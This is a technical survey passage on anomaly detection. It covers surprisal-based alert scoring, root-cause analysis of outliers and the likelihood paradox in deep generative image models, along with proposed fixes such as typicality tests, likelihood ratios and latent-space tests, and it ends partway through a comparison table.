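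Bayes' theorem gives the same result in bits. The prior odds of 1 to 9,999 are 13.3 bits against an anomaly. An alert has a likelihood ratio of 99% to 1%, or 99, which adds 6.6 bits in favour. That leaves 6.7 bits against, or odds of 1 to 101. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.01%.

A study in which false alarms make up a low share of detections may therefore not predict the share on another network. The 43 false alarms on Abilene were less than 1% of the 6,048 five-minute intervals in three weeks. They made up only 10% of detections because the network had hundreds of anomalies. With only three anomalies, the same 43 false alarms would have made up more than 90% of detections.

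Requiring repeated evidence reduces false alarms. In the example above, a second independent alert about the same case would raise the probability of an anomaly from 1% to about 50%. Lee and Xiang recommended judging a whole recording by its error rate instead of raising an alarm at each wrong prediction, and Gu and colleagues required more than 30 high readings in a minute before raising an alarm. Repetition helps less when the false alarms share a cause, such as when a crowd of legitimate users arrives.

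### Finding the cause

A single fault can trigger alerts from many sensors, whose raw scores are hard to compare because the surprisal of a continuous reading depends on its units. Researchers who trace the causes of outliers often use a tail probability instead:

S(x) = −log₂ P(τ(X) ≥ τ(x))

τ measures how extreme a reading is, and the probability refers to normal data. This score is the S-value applied to a sensor. For any continuous measurement, whatever its units, a healthy sensor scores 10 bits or more with a probability of 1/1,024. *Causal-discovery-based root-cause analysis and its application in time-series prediction error diagnosis* (2024) uses the distance from the mean in standard deviations as τ, while *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) uses surprisal, which also works for data with several dimensions or peaks. With surprisal as τ,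 an A in the request log scores 0 bits, a B scores 1, and a C or a D scores 2, so this score also fails to detect a run of As.

Estimating the tail is the main practical difficulty. An operator who only counts past readings can't estimate a probability much below 1/1,000 from 1,000 readings, so scores above about 10 bits depend on assumptions about the shape of the tail.

An operator who adds up the scores from several sensors also needs to correct for their number. Each healthy score averages 1 nat, so ten sensors have an average total of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, which would be alarming from a single sensor. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) describes a correction that converts the total back into a tail score. For n independent healthy sensors, the probability of a total of at least s nats is

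e⁻ˢ × Σ sⁱ/i!, with i running from 0 to n − 1

For ten sensors and 10 nats this is 0.46, so the combined score is only 1.1 bits.

The variable with the largest raw deviation is not always the root cause. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) gives the example of a variable Y that always equals X³. If X is normally distributed and lies five standard deviations from its mean, Y lies about 32 standard deviations from its own, although X is the cause. Both variables get the same tail score, 20.7 bits, because Y is extreme exactly when X is.

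A weak outlier is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. In normal data, X scores at least c bits with probability 2⁻ᶜ, and Y scores at least c + k bits with probability 2^(−c−k). Both happen together with probability at most 2^(−c−k), so when X scores at least c bits, the probability that Y scores at least c + k bits is at most 2⁻ᵏ. An engineer therefore has some reason to start with the highest-scoring sensors. But the bound also holds with X and Y swapped, so the engineer can't tell from the scores alone which variable is the cause.

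*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) uses a causal graph to determine how much each variable contributed to an outlier, and applies the method to extreme river flows. The method includes conditional scores, which measure how unusual a reading is given the readings of its direct causes. Suppose a slow database delays a web service. Both response times are unusual, but the service's is expected given the database's, so its conditional score is low. The database's score is high because none of its own causes explains the delay.

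The method requires a graph of all the causal links and equations for how each variable responds to its causes. Operators of large systems often lack these, and they may have only one example of the fault. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) addresses the single-example problem. It proves that low-scoring anomalies are unlikely to cause higher-scoring ones in polytrees, which are causal graphs with at most one path between any two variables. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that shortlists possible causes without a known graph, even when variables influence each other in a loop. This method assumes that the relationships are linear and that the disturbance is strong and spreads through the system in the same way as normal variation.

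## Why do generative models assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images?

An image classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object will give one of those ten labels to any picture, even a picture of something else. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed fitting a density model to the classifier's training inputs and withholding the prediction whenever the model assigns a new input a low density. The classifier has seen few examples like that input, so there is little reason to trust its prediction. Bishop's rule is a threshold on surprisal, with density in place of probability, so an input with an unusually high density always passes.

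Applying Bishop's rule to photographs requires a generative model, which learns the distribution of whole images and can produce new ones. By 2018 neural networks modelled images well enough to try this. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a network called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. Glow gave the house numbers a higher density than the animals and vehicles, so the rule would not have flagged them as anomalies.

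### A gap of 3,300 bits

Researchers usually report these scores in bits per dimension, which is an image's surprisal divided by the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, so a model that assigned every possible image the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension. Scores are comparable between two collections with the same image size because densities, which depend on the choice of units, are always measured here per brightness level.

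| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 | 6,319 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 | 1,437 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 | 989 |

The average image of a house number has about 3,300 bits less surprisal than the average CIFAR-10 test image. Similarly, the average handwritten digit from MNIST has about 880 bits less surprisal than the average image from FashionMNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing.

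The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped. A model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers, as Bishop would have expected. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports that Glow had an AUROC of 0.055 when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers were the anomalies, and 0.991 when the datasets were swapped. With photographs of celebrities as the anomalies, the CIFAR-10 model scored 0.529, close to guessing.

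Besides Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in RealNVP (an older model of the same type), in a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and in a variational autoencoder, which generates images from a compressed code. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not help, and neither would stopping the training early, because the gap was there throughout. A uniform grey image scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far below any real photograph, while random noise scored 15.773. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that certain energy-based models, which learn an unnormalised score for each image, do give these outliers lower likelihoods, but its experiments suggest that the densities of those models can be inaccurate far from the training data.

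### The typical set

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be one that the model almost never produces. The request log has the same property. In a log of 1,000 healthy requests, the most probable sequence is 1,000 As, with a surprisal of 1,000 bits. Almost every healthy log instead has a surprisal within 80 bits of 1,750. Each of these mixed logs is far less probable than the all-A log, but there are so many of them that together they hold nearly all the probability. They make up the typical set, which contains every log x of n requests that satisfies

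|−(1/n) log₂ P(x) − H(P)| ≤ ε

for some small ε. As n grows, the probability of this set approaches 1.

For continuous data, the standard example is a Gaussian distribution with d independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), which is highest at the centre. But the volume available at distance r grows as r^(d−1), so the probability of landing at that distance is proportional to

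r^(d−1) e^(−r²/2)

For a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the product of the density and the volume of a thin shell at radius r peaks at r² = d − 1, so samples concentrate in a thin shell of radius about √d. For d = 3,072, the radius is 55.4, and the samples' distances from the centre have a standard deviation of only 0.7. The centre has 2,216 bits less surprisal than a typical sample, but the chance of drawing a sample near it is negligible.

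Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* that house numbers occupy a similar place in the CIFAR-10 model. This would explain why the model gives house numbers a high density but never generates anything that looks like one. Likewise, the FashionMNIST model never generates an all-black image, although that image had the highest density of any input they tried on it.

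The shell alone does not explain why house numbers fall inside it. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2018 paper had pointed to a difference in pixel values, which have similar means in the two collections but vary less in the house numbers. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with d = 3,072, and new data have the same mean but a 10% smaller standard deviation in every coordinate. Their average surprisal is then 421 bits lower than that of ordinary samples. The surprisal of ordinary samples has a standard deviation of only 57 bits, so almost every new point is less surprising than almost every normal one. If the model has instead learned the narrower data, the wider data average 520 bits more surprisal than normal, and Bishop's rule works.

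Nalisnick and colleagues tested this by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. They also derived an approximate formula for a simplified Glow. It predicts that SVHN images will receive higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images whatever parameters training produces, which is consistent with the failure of the five-model average. They call the approximation crude because it describes each dataset only by its means and variances.

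Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, rightly object that the typical set is an arbitrary boundary between normal and abnormal. In the request log, we could remove one mixed log from the set and put the all-A log in its place. The new set would be just as small and slightly more probable, so neither size nor probability is a reason to leave the all-A log out. We suspect 1,000 As because a plausible fault would produce them, whereas no plausible fault would produce one particular mixed log.

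### Entropy

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, offer an explanation that does not mention shells. Average surprisal is the entropy of the data plus the relative entropy from the data to the model. Even a perfect model of P will therefore find data from Q less surprising than its own whenever

H(P) − H(Q) > D(Q||P)

The fault that leaves only A requests meets this condition. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that CIFAR-10 is visibly more complex than SVHN and so probably has much more entropy. They did not measure either entropy, which is hard to do in so many dimensions.

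The scores in the table allow a rough estimate of the entropy and relative entropy. A model's average surprisal can't be below the entropy of the data, so the entropy of house numbers is at most 6,319 bits per image. The CIFAR-10 model's average surprisal on house numbers is 7,339 bits, so the relative entropy from house numbers to that model is at least 1,020 bits. If we treat each model's score on its own kind of image as the entropy, switching from photographs to house numbers lowers entropy by 4,322 bits and adds 1,020 bits of relative entropy, for a net fall of 3,302 bits. The CIFAR-10 model is a poor model of house numbers, but their entropy is so low that it still assigns them higher likelihood than photographs.

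This explains the direction of the effect. When a model trained on house numbers is tested on photographs, the photographs have higher entropy than the training images, so both terms raise surprisal. It also explains the uniform grey image, since a source that always sends the same image has zero entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem add that if the gap between the averages is large compared with the spread of individual scores, nearly every simple image will receive a higher likelihood than nearly every complex one.

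However, the decomposition holds for good and bad models alike, so it doesn't show whether the CIFAR-10 model is good. A relative entropy of about 1,000 bits may be far too small. If a house number could never be a CIFAR-10 image, a perfect model would give it a probability of 0, and the relative entropy would be infinite. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the problem.

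### Estimation error

Zhang and colleagues make that point their main argument. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes it can produce. They think it reasonable to assume that the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, because nobody would expect the source of CIFAR-10 images to produce a house number, however many images were drawn. If so, a perfect model would detect every house number, and the high likelihoods must be errors in the models we have.

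Even a small error can make a model assign high likelihood to unfamiliar images. In their example, normal images come from a set of a million, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar images should have probability 0. Suppose a model mistakenly spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the unfamiliar images. Each of them then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million, while each normal image has a slightly lower probability of 0.99 in a million. The mistake adds only 0.014 bits of surprisal to each normal image, and only one generated image in a hundred would look wrong.

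With real images, the error could be far smaller still. If, as a rough approximation, every house-number image had the average surprisal under each model, there would be about 2^6,319 such images, each with a probability of 2^(−7,339) under the CIFAR-10 model. Their total probability would be about 2^(−1,020), an error too small to notice in the model's samples or in its scores on photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also explain why the error would favour simple images. There are many more ways to arrange pixels into a texture than into a smooth surface, so a small amount of misplaced probability adds more to the likelihood of each image when it is spread over smooth images than over textured ones. This is close to the entropy argument, because the entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of the number of outcomes.

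To show that the models could do better, they retrained PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, to give clothing a high likelihood and digits a low one. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average surprisal of clothing rose by only about 17 bits per image, or less than 1%. Kirichenko and colleagues did the same with RealNVP, but found that the improvement did not extend to other anomalies. A model trained to give celebrity photographs a low likelihood still gave house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 images.

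As Zhang and colleagues say, the assumption that the supports do not overlap cannot be tested. They defend it by noting that no detector can be perfect when supports overlap, which is true but weak evidence. If the source of CIFAR-10 images produced an image of a house number with probability 2^(−1,020), the supports would overlap, but the best detector's error rate could be just as small, and no experiment could distinguish it from zero.

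### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues looked inside the models to see which features of an image raise its likelihood. Glow and RealNVP are normalising flows, networks that turn an image into Gaussian noise through a series of reversible steps. A typical step leaves half of the pixels alone and uses them to transform each of the others:

y = (x + t) × eˢ

Here x is the old value of a pixel and y the new one, and the network computes t and s from the pixels that this step leaves unchanged. The image's log-density is the log-density of the final noise plus the sum of all the s values. A large s raises this sum, but it also magnifies any difference between x and −t, which pushes y away from 0 and makes the noise less probable. A large s therefore gives a net gain only where −t predicts x well. If the prediction error is ten times smaller, the step can multiply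 it by ten times as much and produce the same y, which adds log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to the image's log-likelihood for that pixel.

A network can predict a pixel well from its neighbours, which usually have similar colours. This works for photographs of frogs without the network learning what a frog looks like, and it works even better for house numbers, which have large patches of a single colour. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP model on images of clothing and then gave it a handwritten digit, and it predicted the missing pixels accurately.

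They found a second, less obvious mechanism. They made each step predict one half of the image from the other half, which prevents the network from using adjacent pixels. The first step predicted poorly, but later steps reconstructed half of a digit almost perfectly, because the first step had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next step decoded it.

If these shortcuts cause the problem, blocking them should help. Kirichenko and colleagues forced the predictions through a layer that could carry only a few numbers. The clothing model then gave digits a lower likelihood than clothing. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the same change narrowed the gap, but house numbers still scored slightly higher than faces.

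Replacing the pixels with more meaningful features worked better. The researchers ran each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on a much larger collection of labelled photographs, and fitted the flow to the resulting 1,792 features. The AUROC for distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.06 to 0.73. There were still more than half as many features as pixel values, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole explanation. But EfficientNet's training gave this detector information about objects that the pixel-based models lacked.

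The explanation for flows extends naturally to PixelCNN, which also predicts pixels from nearby ones. It does not cover variational autoencoders, which show the same effect but work differently.

### Would a perfect model fail too?

The four explanations disagree mainly about whether a perfect model of CIFAR-10 could give images of house numbers a high likelihood. The typical-set and entropy accounts imply that it could, but Zhang and colleagues say it would give them zero likelihood. The answer depends on whether the source of CIFAR-10 images could ever produce a house number, which we can't determine from any finite collection of photographs.

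For the models that people can train in practice, the accounts are compatible. Training lowers the surprisal that a model assigns to its training images. If the model gives house numbers a total probability of 2^(−1,020), removing that probability would improve the training score by only about 2^(−1,020) bits. Kirichenko and colleagues prove a stronger result, that for any bounded density and any finite list of unfamiliar images, another density agrees with the first on every training image and is as high as we like on the unfamiliar ones. Both densities get the same training score, so which one the model learns depends on the network's design, and these networks assign higher density to images whose pixels are easy to predict. Such images have low entropy, and the model rarely or never generates them because their total probability is tiny.

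A better score on ordinary photographs is therefore not evidence that a model will flag house numbers as unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues' retraining experiment also supports this, since the model that separated clothing from digits perfectly had a slightly worse score on clothing.

### Why the effect is rare in tables

Most monitoring systems use tables of separate measurements, such as a borrower's age, income and debts, instead of images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested whether likelihood also fails on tables, using all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection of anomaly-detection problems. For each dataset, they trained a simple flow called NICE on half of the normal cases, then tested it on the other half and all the anomalies.

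Likelihood alone had a mean AUROC of 0.858, higher than any of the 13 other detectors tested. The next best averaged 0.836. Likelihood fell below 0.5 on only one dataset, a set of yeast protein measurements, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 on that dataset, so its anomalies were hard for most of the detectors to identify.

Kim and colleagues count the image effect as present only if most of the other detectors beat the flow and every one of those wins is large. This definition is lenient towards the flow, because one narrow win is enough to rule out the effect. But the conclusion does not depend on the definition, since no detector beat the flow by more than 0.17 on any tabular dataset, whereas the gap for CIFAR-10 and SVHN exceeds 0.8. A more serious limitation is that they chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on the same datasets,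 which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

They give two reasons for the difference between tables and images. One is the number of dimensions, which is below 100 in most of the tabular datasets. When entropy falls by more than the relative entropy, each additional independent dimension can add to the error. In the request log, if only A requests remain, surprisal has an AUROC of 0.25 for a single request but about 0.0005 for a batch of ten, because the faulty batch's surprisal can at best equal that of a healthy batch.

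Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimensionality on images by reducing them to a smaller number of roughly independent features. With CIFAR-100, a collection similar to CIFAR-10, as the normal data and images of house numbers as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 features to 0.349 with 30. Using fewer dimensions reduced the failure but did not eliminate it. High dimensionality also does not always cause failure, since the flow's AUROC was 0.875 on a table of internet advertisements with 1,555 columns.

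The other reason is that columns in a table tend to be less correlated than neighbouring pixels. A borrower's age, for example, is a much weaker predictor of their debts than a pixel is of its neighbour. Kim and colleagues measured this indirectly by estimating how many directions the data vary in. For CIFAR-10, the estimates were 11 and 26, out of 3,072 dimensions. For one table of telescope measurements, they were 5 and 7, out of 10. A flow trained on such a table has fewer shortcuts like the ones Kirichenko and colleagues found. Kim and colleagues did not include raw genetic data, which can have tens of thousands of strongly correlated columns.

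A threshold on likelihood is therefore a sensible first detector for a monitor that reads a few dozen different measurements. But the result applies only to the kinds of anomaly in ADBench. Even with few dimensions, likelihood can miss a fault that makes data more regular, such as the only-A fault or a sensor stuck at its usual reading. A single sensor can also produce high-dimensional input. An hour of readings taken every second, treated as one input, has 3,600 dimensions, more than a CIFAR-10 photograph, and neighbouring readings may be as strongly correlated as neighbouring pixels.

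## Do typicality tests and likelihood ratios repair the likelihood score?

Bishop's rule flags an image only when its surprisal is too high, so it misses simple unfamiliar images, whose surprisal is lower than normal. Researchers have tried two repairs that keep the same generative model. A typicality test also flags images whose surprisal is too low. A likelihood ratio subtracts the surprisal of the same image under a second, more general model. In most tests, either change raises the AUROC for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10 from about 0.1 or less to roughly 0.8 or more. But both do worse than raw likelihood on some other pairs of datasets.

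### Flagging surprisal that is too low

In their 2019 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues turned the idea of the typical set into a test for a batch of M inputs:

1. Train the model and compute the average surprisal of its training data.
2. Set aside some normal images that the model has not seen, and draw many random batches of M images from them.
3. For each batch, compute the gap between its average surprisal and the training average, ignoring the sign.
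4. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these gaps.
5. Flag a new batch if its gap exceeds the threshold.

Statisticians call this kind of resampling the bootstrap. It sets a threshold suited to the batch size without any examples of anomalies.

The test can detect the fault that leaves only A requests, which lowers average surprisal to 0.75 bits below its healthy value. Only 0.56% of healthy batches of ten requests have an average surprisal at least that far from the healthy value in either direction, so a test with a false-positive rate of 1% flags a batch of ten As.

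The table shows how often the test flagged batches of unfamiliar images. It flagged at most 5% of normal batches in these experiments.

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
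| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Printed letters | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Handwritten digits | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Variational autoencoder, clothing | Handwritten digits | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Variational autoencoder, clothing | Printed letters | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Larger batches help only if there is a real difference in average surprisal, which remains as chance variation averages out. PixelCNN gave the letters almost the same distribution of surprisals as the clothing, so the test missed them at every batch size, although it caught them easily with the autoencoder. The test did even worse at detecting CIFAR-10 photographs with a Glow model trained on celebrity faces. The photographs' average surprisal was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so no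 threshold could flag the photographs without also flagging the faces.

In the request log, for example, the faulty mix of a quarter As and three quarters Bs has the same average surprisal as healthy traffic. The average also varies less from batch to batch than it does in healthy traffic, so the test flags large faulty batches less often than large healthy ones.

Anomalies with normal surprisal can still differ from normal data in other ways. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried a test that compares how the log-density changes when each pixel changes. With the same PixelCNN, this test flagged every batch of ten letters.

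Testing a batch is useful only if all its images come from the same source, and an operator often has to judge one image at a time. The single-image version of the typicality test scores an image by the gap between its surprisal and the training average. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this score raised Glow's AUROC for house numbers from 0.064 to 0.870, but reached only 0.548 for photographs from CIFAR-100.

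### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, began with a problem in medical diagnosis. A program that identifies bacteria from DNA fragments will receive DNA from species that were undiscovered when it was trained, and it should not assign them to a known group. The researchers trained a model on 250-letter fragments from ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on fragments from 60 groups discovered after 2016. Surprisal separated the new groups from the known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

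The model's likelihoods depended heavily on how many of a fragment's letters were G or C. This share varies widely among bacteria, so a new species can get a high likelihood just by having a favourable share. Ren and colleagues therefore tried to remove the effect of such general features:

1. Train the main model on normal data.
2. Make a damaged copy of the training data by replacing a random share of the letters or pixels, usually 10% to 20%, with other values.
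3. Train a background model with the same design on the damaged copy. A penalty on large parameters can help to stop it from learning fine detail.
4. Score each new input by its surprisal under the main model minus its surprisal under the background model, and flag high scores.

The damage is meant to destroy the patterns that distinguish the known groups but preserve general features, such as the share of G and C. If both models describe these general features equally well, the features add the same surprisal to each model's score and cancel in the likelihood ratio.

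On the bacteria, the ratio raised the AUROC to 0.755. At the threshold that detected 80% of fragments from new groups, the ratio still flagged 47% of the familiar ones, compared with 66% for surprisal alone. The improvement was much larger on images. The AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for handwritten digits under a PixelCNN++ model of clothing, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for house numbers under a model of CIFAR-10. The digits had received a high likelihood because of their black background pixels, which both models in the ratio predicted well.

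Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage and the strength of the penalty using other anomalies, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. They could also tune the damage on simulated anomalies, but either way someone has to guess what future anomalies will look like.

### Why the entropy cancels

Suppose the new data come from Q, the main model is P and the background model is R. The average surprisal under each model is the entropy of Q plus a relative entropy, so the average score is

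[H(Q) + D(Q||P)] − [H(Q) + D(Q||R)] = D(Q||P) − D(Q||R)

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use this cancellation to explain why likelihood ratios often succeed where likelihood alone fails. They contrast ratios with the typicality test, which accounts for the entropy of the normal data but not that of the incoming data.

If the main model is perfect, normal data have an average score of −D(P||R). Anomalies therefore score higher on average only if

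D(Q||R) < D(Q||P) + D(P||R)

The background model may describe the anomalies worse than it describes normal data, but only by less than D(Q||P).

A poor choice of R can bring the entropy back. If the background model for the request log gives every type a probability of 1/4, the ratio only subtracts 2 bits from every surprisal, and the only-A fault still looks less suspicious than healthy traffic. In the formula, D(Q||R) equals 2 − H(Q), which puts the canceled entropy of Q back into the score.

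A background model that adapts to each batch works better. If it weights all possible sets of four request probabilities equally, ten As score +1.8 bits, while a typical healthy batch of five As, three Bs, one C and one D scores about −3.5 bits. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best background model would be the distribution of the anomalies, so any other choice is in effect a guess about that distribution.

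Ren's method worked poorly when Morningstar and colleagues tried it with Glow instead of PixelCNN++. With a model of CIFAR-10, the ratio's AUROC was within 0.001 of that for likelihood alone on all eight kinds of anomaly they tested. This would happen if the background model gave every image nearly the same surprisal, like the model that gives each request type a probability of 1/4. With models trained on other images, the ratio sometimes did worse than likelihood alone. When the anomalies were CIFAR-10 photographs, it lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.819 under a model of house numbers and from 0.404 to 0.323 under a model of faces. Morningstar and colleagues suggest that the method may suit models that predict one pixel at a time, because they can assign a separate likelihood to each part of an image.

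A likelihood ratio also cancels the effect that the choice of coordinates has on each density. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* by converting 20 CIFAR-10 images from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. The images' scores shifted by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, while the gap between CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers is 1.07. They point out, however, that Ren's method brings back some of this dependence on coordinates, because replacing pixels with uniformly random values has a different effect in each colour system.

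### File size as a background model

An image compressor can serve as a general model of images, because a file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, just as a codeword's length corresponds to the surprisal of a letter. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) therefore compress each image losslessly and subtract the file size from the model's surprisal. Their score is a practical version of randomness deficiency, with the compressor in place of the shortest program.

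For models trained on CIFAR-10, likelihood closely followed compressed file size, with a correlation of −0.90 or stronger for every compressor tested. File size alone had an AUROC of 0.077 for house numbers, about the same as Glow's 0.083.

Subtracting the size of the FLIF-compressed file raised Glow's AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for house numbers, from 0.621 to 0.863 for faces, and from 0.582 to 0.736 for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is weaker than it looks, because Serrà and colleagues compared anomalies with the images Glow had trained on. In the same comparison, new CIFAR-10 images, which are not anomalies, had an AUROC of 0.618. With PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was only 0.535.

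The choice of compressor can decide the result. With Glow trained on clothing images, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues expected better compressors to give better detection, but JPEG2000 beat FLIF, 0.974 to 0.950, at detecting house numbers with the model trained on CIFAR-10.

### Ensembles and density of states

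If several models trained on the same data disagree about an image, they have probably seen few images like it. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) proposed a score based on this idea, named after the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion. It takes the average log-likelihood across an ensemble of models and subtracts the variance:

WAIC(x) = mean of log P(x) − variance of log P(x)

A low value indicates an anomaly. The original paper reported an AUROC of 1.000 for detecting house numbers with models trained on CIFAR-10, but Nalisnick and colleagues could not replicate it. Morningstar and colleagues got 0.143 with five models.

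Morningstar and colleagues proposed density of states estimation, which checks whether several statistics of an image have values that are common among normal images. For Glow, the statistics are the image's log-likelihood and the two parts that add up to it: the log-density of the final noise and the total stretching by the network's steps. The method estimates each statistic's density from the training data, adds the logarithms of the three densities at the image's values, and flags images with a low total.

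This can detect an image whose likelihood is normal only because an unusually high value in one part offsets an unusually low value in the other. For CIFAR-10 photographs under a model of faces, the single-image typicality test had an AUROC of 0.634, and density of states had 0.861. Under a model of CIFAR-10, density of states reached 0.973 for house numbers but only 0.569 for CIFAR-100, which is barely better than chance.

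Dauncey and colleagues use another statistic, which measures how much the parameters in each layer would change if the network trained on the new input. Their method beat the typicality test on most combinations of model and dataset they tried.

### Does any older score work everywhere?

Newer generative models have the same bias towards simple images. Dauncey and colleagues found it in diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found it in a more recent type of flow.

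*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compared six existing scores on ten dataset pairs, using the same type of flow throughout. The scores were likelihood, a compression score, a likelihood ratio, two typicality scores and a mixture model fitted to several statistics. Five ranked first among these six on at least one pair, and each of the six fell below 0.5 on at least one.

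For example, the likelihood ratio scored 0.851 for house numbers under a CIFAR-10 model but only 0.087 for clothing under a model of handwritten digits. Raw likelihood scored 0.026 and 0.979 on the same two pairs. One typicality score measures how far an image's noise lies from the shell where Gaussian samples concentrate. It scored 0.934 for the house numbers and 0.006 for the clothing.

### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

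Kim and Yoon's own method raises the entropy of unfamiliar images instead of correcting the score afterwards. They first added slight random noise to house numbers but not to CIFAR-10 photographs. Once the noise had a standard deviation of about 1% of the brightness range, the AUROC approached 1. This supports the view that low entropy had given the house numbers their high likelihood. But a real detector doesn't know in advance which images are unfamiliar, so Kim and Yoon use similarity to the training data as a guide:

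1. Convert every training image into features with ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet.
2. Find the training image whose features are most similar to those of the new image, and call their similarity λ.
3. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 × (1 − λ) to the new image, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.
4. Flag the noisy image if the flow gives it a low likelihood.

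An image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.16. The AUROC ranged from 0.921 to 1.000 across the ten pairs, varying far less than it did for any of the six existing scores.

However, the similarity λ alone did slightly better than the full method, winning on five pairs, tying on four and losing on one by 0.0003. The flow also worked about as well when Kim and Yoon gave it only the noise, without the image. The flow can then respond only to the amount of noise, which depends on λ, so the detection must come from the ResNet features.

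Kim and Yoon also tested whether the flow helps when the similarity score is weak. They replaced λ with random numbers that separated normal from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of about 0.76, and the full method raised this to between 0.78 and 0.82. But they used a flow trained on house numbers, whose raw likelihood alone scored above 0.99 on the same anomalies, so adding the weak similarity score made the results worse.

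### Looking for patterns in the noise

A normalising flow should turn a familiar image into noise whose 3,072 values look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The distance from the centre checks only one property of that noise. A checkerboard pattern can lie exactly on the typical shell and still look nothing like random noise. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test the values more thoroughly:

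1. Run the flow on the image to obtain its noise.
2. Use the Anderson-Darling statistic to measure how far the distribution of the values departs from a standard Gaussian.
3. Compute the strength of each spatial frequency in the noise, and divide the standard deviation of these strengths by their mean. The result is close to 1 for random noise and higher if there is a repeating pattern.
4. Rank each of the two results among those of normal images held out from training, and use the higher rank as the score.

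An operator can set the false-positive rate using only normal images. Bomatter and colleagues compared this latent-space test with older methods on six pairs of datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training images → unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Typicality | File size (PNG) | WAIC | Density of states | Latent-space test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
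| CIFAR-10 → faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
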